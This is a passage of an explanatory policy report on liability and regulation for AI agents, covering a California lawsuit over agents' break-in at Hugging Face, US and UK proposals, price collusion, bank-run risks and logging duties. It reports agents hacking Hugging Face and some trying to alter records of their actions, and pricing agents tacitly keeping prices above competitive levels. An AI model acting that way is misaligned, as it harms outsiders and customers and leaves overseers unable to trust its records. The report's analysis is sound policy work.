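### Lawsuits and bills in the United States

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the company endangered the public by building AI without safeguards. The agents were being tested, not sold, so rules for consumer products would fit the case poorly. The case may show whether more general law can hold a developer responsible for what its agents do to outsiders.

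This is also an unusually easy case for liability, because investigators traced the attack to one company, which has admitted that its agents were responsible and can afford to pay. If California loses, victims of a less visible failure by a smaller company will have even less reason to expect compensation. Even a win will be a poor guide to cases where nobody can establish whose agent did the damage.

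Criminal law is poorly suited to attacks by AI agents. Hacking offences generally require that a person intended to get into a computer, and no person seems to have intended that in the Hugging Face attack. A bipartisan group of senators wants makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability, partly to prevent attacks by rogue agents (Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). Extending liability to users would put pressure on careless deployers, but it could also punish people for faults they could not have found.

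To protect consumers, Senator Mark Warner has proposed a federal registry of trusted agents and a duty for agents to act like fiduciaries (CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*). A fiduciary, such as a trustee, must put the client's interests before their own. The duty would rule out steering a customer to a worse fridge for a commission, even one disclosed in the small print, but it wouldn't prevent honest mistakes.

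The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, has also begun work on standards for agents. The standards are voluntary, but courts could use them as a measure of reasonable care.

American retailers and airlines are making their own rules for agents. Amazon has blocked shopping agents from its main site, Walmart lets them in through its own gateway, and United Airlines has banned transactions by unauthorised agents, according to a report in The Register cited by KBY Technologies. A company can change such rules in a day, but it will write them to protect itself. A ban on rivals' agents may also protect it from competition.

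### Harm that no single company causes

All these laws depend on identifying a company that did something wrong. But agents can cause harm together even when each agent, and the company behind it, behaves acceptably.

Pricing is one area where existing rules may fall short. In several experiments that the DRCF's paper cites, agents based on language models set prices above the competitive level and kept them there, although nobody had told them to cooperate. British competition law prohibits companies from coordinating their prices. But if each agent learns on its own that undercutting its rival leads to a price war, there may be no agreement for the CMA to find, even though customers would still pay more. The experiments took place in simulated markets, so nobody knows how common this is in real ones.

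The CMA can investigate a whole market under the Enterprise Act 2002 and order changes even if no company has broken the law, so existing law doesn't always need a culprit. But a market investigation can take 18 months or more, while agents can change their pricing every few minutes.

Central bankers have a similar worry about financial markets, where slow remedies are no use. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in 2025 that if many firms use similar AI models, they could take similar positions and sell at the same time, which would worsen a fall in prices. It also said that a trading model might learn that market stress is profitable and act to cause it.

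Ordinary customers' agents could have a similar effect on a bank. Suppose agents manage £1 billion of a bank's £10 billion in deposits, and all of them read the same false report that the bank is in trouble. Moving the money is a sensible precaution for each customer, but together the agents withdraw the full £1 billion within minutes, before the bank can issue a denial. By the next morning the withdrawals may have put the bank in real trouble, even though no agent malfunctioned in a way a court would recognise.

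Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, has asked whether markets need market-wide circuit breakers, which automatically stop trading after a sharp fall. For most of the trading day in the United States, a 7% drop in the S&P 500 share index halts all share trading for 15 minutes, while the London Stock Exchange pauses trading in individual shares. Circuit breakers are attractive for trading by AI agents because they work without anyone first finding out who caused the fall, or whether anyone did, and they give people time to investigate.

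Halting share trading also has drawbacks. Traders who expect a halt may rush to sell before it begins, and anyone who urgently needs cash has to wait. A halt also wouldn't stop withdrawals from the invented bank, and freezing people's current accounts is a much more serious step than pausing a stock exchange. So Breeden's question is easier to answer for markets than for banking, and some of the most useful protection may come from slowing only the transfers that agents make.

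### How strongly liability discourages harm

Liability works after the damage is done, but the prospect of paying can make companies careful beforehand. How careful depends roughly on this:

*expected payment per error = chance of a successful claim × the smaller of the damage and what the company can pay*

Suppose an agent's typical error costs its victim £1,000 and one victim in ten makes a successful claim. The company then expects to pay £100 per error. A safeguard that costs £300 for every error it prevents would clearly benefit society, but the company would lose £200 per prevented error by using it. If an error instead does £50 million of damage and the company has only £2 million, its victims would recover only 4% of their losses even if they won every case.

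Even one successful claim in ten may be optimistic. The gym customer who lost a waiting-list place because of someone else's agent had no contract with the agent's suppliers, and without a contract, British courts rarely award compensation for a lost opportunity. Data protection law gives more protection in such cases because it covers anyone whose personal data a company handles, customer or not. Someone who discovers that an agent has emailed their medical details to the wrong person can complain to the ICO and claim compensation.

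Regulators can fine companies for harm even when few victims bring claims. If an agent overcharges 10,000 customers by £30 each, hardly any will sue, but the CMA can fine the company £300,000 or more once it learns of the problem. Companies must already report many personal data breaches to the ICO within 72 hours. A similar duty for serious agent failures would give regulators some of the figures now missing from public incident databases.

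The DRCF's paper urges providers and deployers to keep traceable records of their agents' actions. These records should be stored somewhere the agents can't write to, because some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack tried to alter records of what they had done.

Compulsory insurance could cover damage that a company is too small to pay for, as it does for drivers. Insurers might also charge less for an agent with narrow permissions, which would reward caution before anything went wrong. But insurers need data on past losses to set a price, and none could cover the worldwide disaster that Amodei fears, so harm on that scale would have to be prevented.

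### Whether new rules would come too early

The CMA doesn't favour sweeping new rules for now because they might be "heavy-handed" (Bristows, *AI agents are starting to act for consumers*). It has concentrated on research and guidance because the technology is young and nobody knows how it will develop (Linklaters, *Custobots and consumer law*).

Laws that require a specific safeguard can become outdated. In 2025, for example, a legislator worried about coding agents might reasonably have required a person to approve every command. In Anthropic's later experiment, an automatic check caught far more of the dangerous commands than people did. A law requiring human approval would have made companies keep the weaker safeguard, and perhaps left them little reason to develop the better one. General standards such as "reasonable care" stay useful longer, because what counts as reasonable changes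 as safeguards improve.

The EU's experience also gives this argument some support. Its lawmakers set the high-risk categories before most current agents were on sale, then had to postpone the duties those categories carry. The categories still leave out agents that spend people's money.

Keeping the existing rules, however, leaves companies guessing for years, because general standards become clear only through guidance and court cases. Some firms have asked for more direction, including coordination between regulators and rules based on outcomes and tied to levels of autonomy, according to MLex's *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026). The headline suggests that regulators also see a gap between what agents do and what current oversight can handle.

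In October the ICO made enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the AI Security Institute about recent tests of agents, and found nobody in breach. It insisted that autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance" (quoted in Neely, 2026, *AI agents*). In the same announcement, it acknowledged that the way companies train models is technically hard to reconcile with data protection law, and said it was raising the matter with the government.

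The objection to early rules applies most strongly to rules that prescribe a design, and much less to duties to report serious failures, keep reliable logs, carry insurance or name one company that a customer can complain to. These duties would make sense whether people or software approve an agent's actions. They would also make existing law work better, since most of its weaknesses here are failures to find out what happened or to get the right company to pay. Stopping agents from amplifying a market panic would still require measures like Breeden's.

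Waiting also leaves some decisions to the companies that move first. Loosemore notes that the British government has not published a position on agents that use public services for citizens, and warns that large technology companies will set the terms if it doesn't. A shopper can return an unwanted purchase, but someone whose agent enters the wrong income on a benefits claim may have to repay the money months later, perhaps with a penalty. Consumer law won't decide whether the department should treat the mistake as the claimant's.
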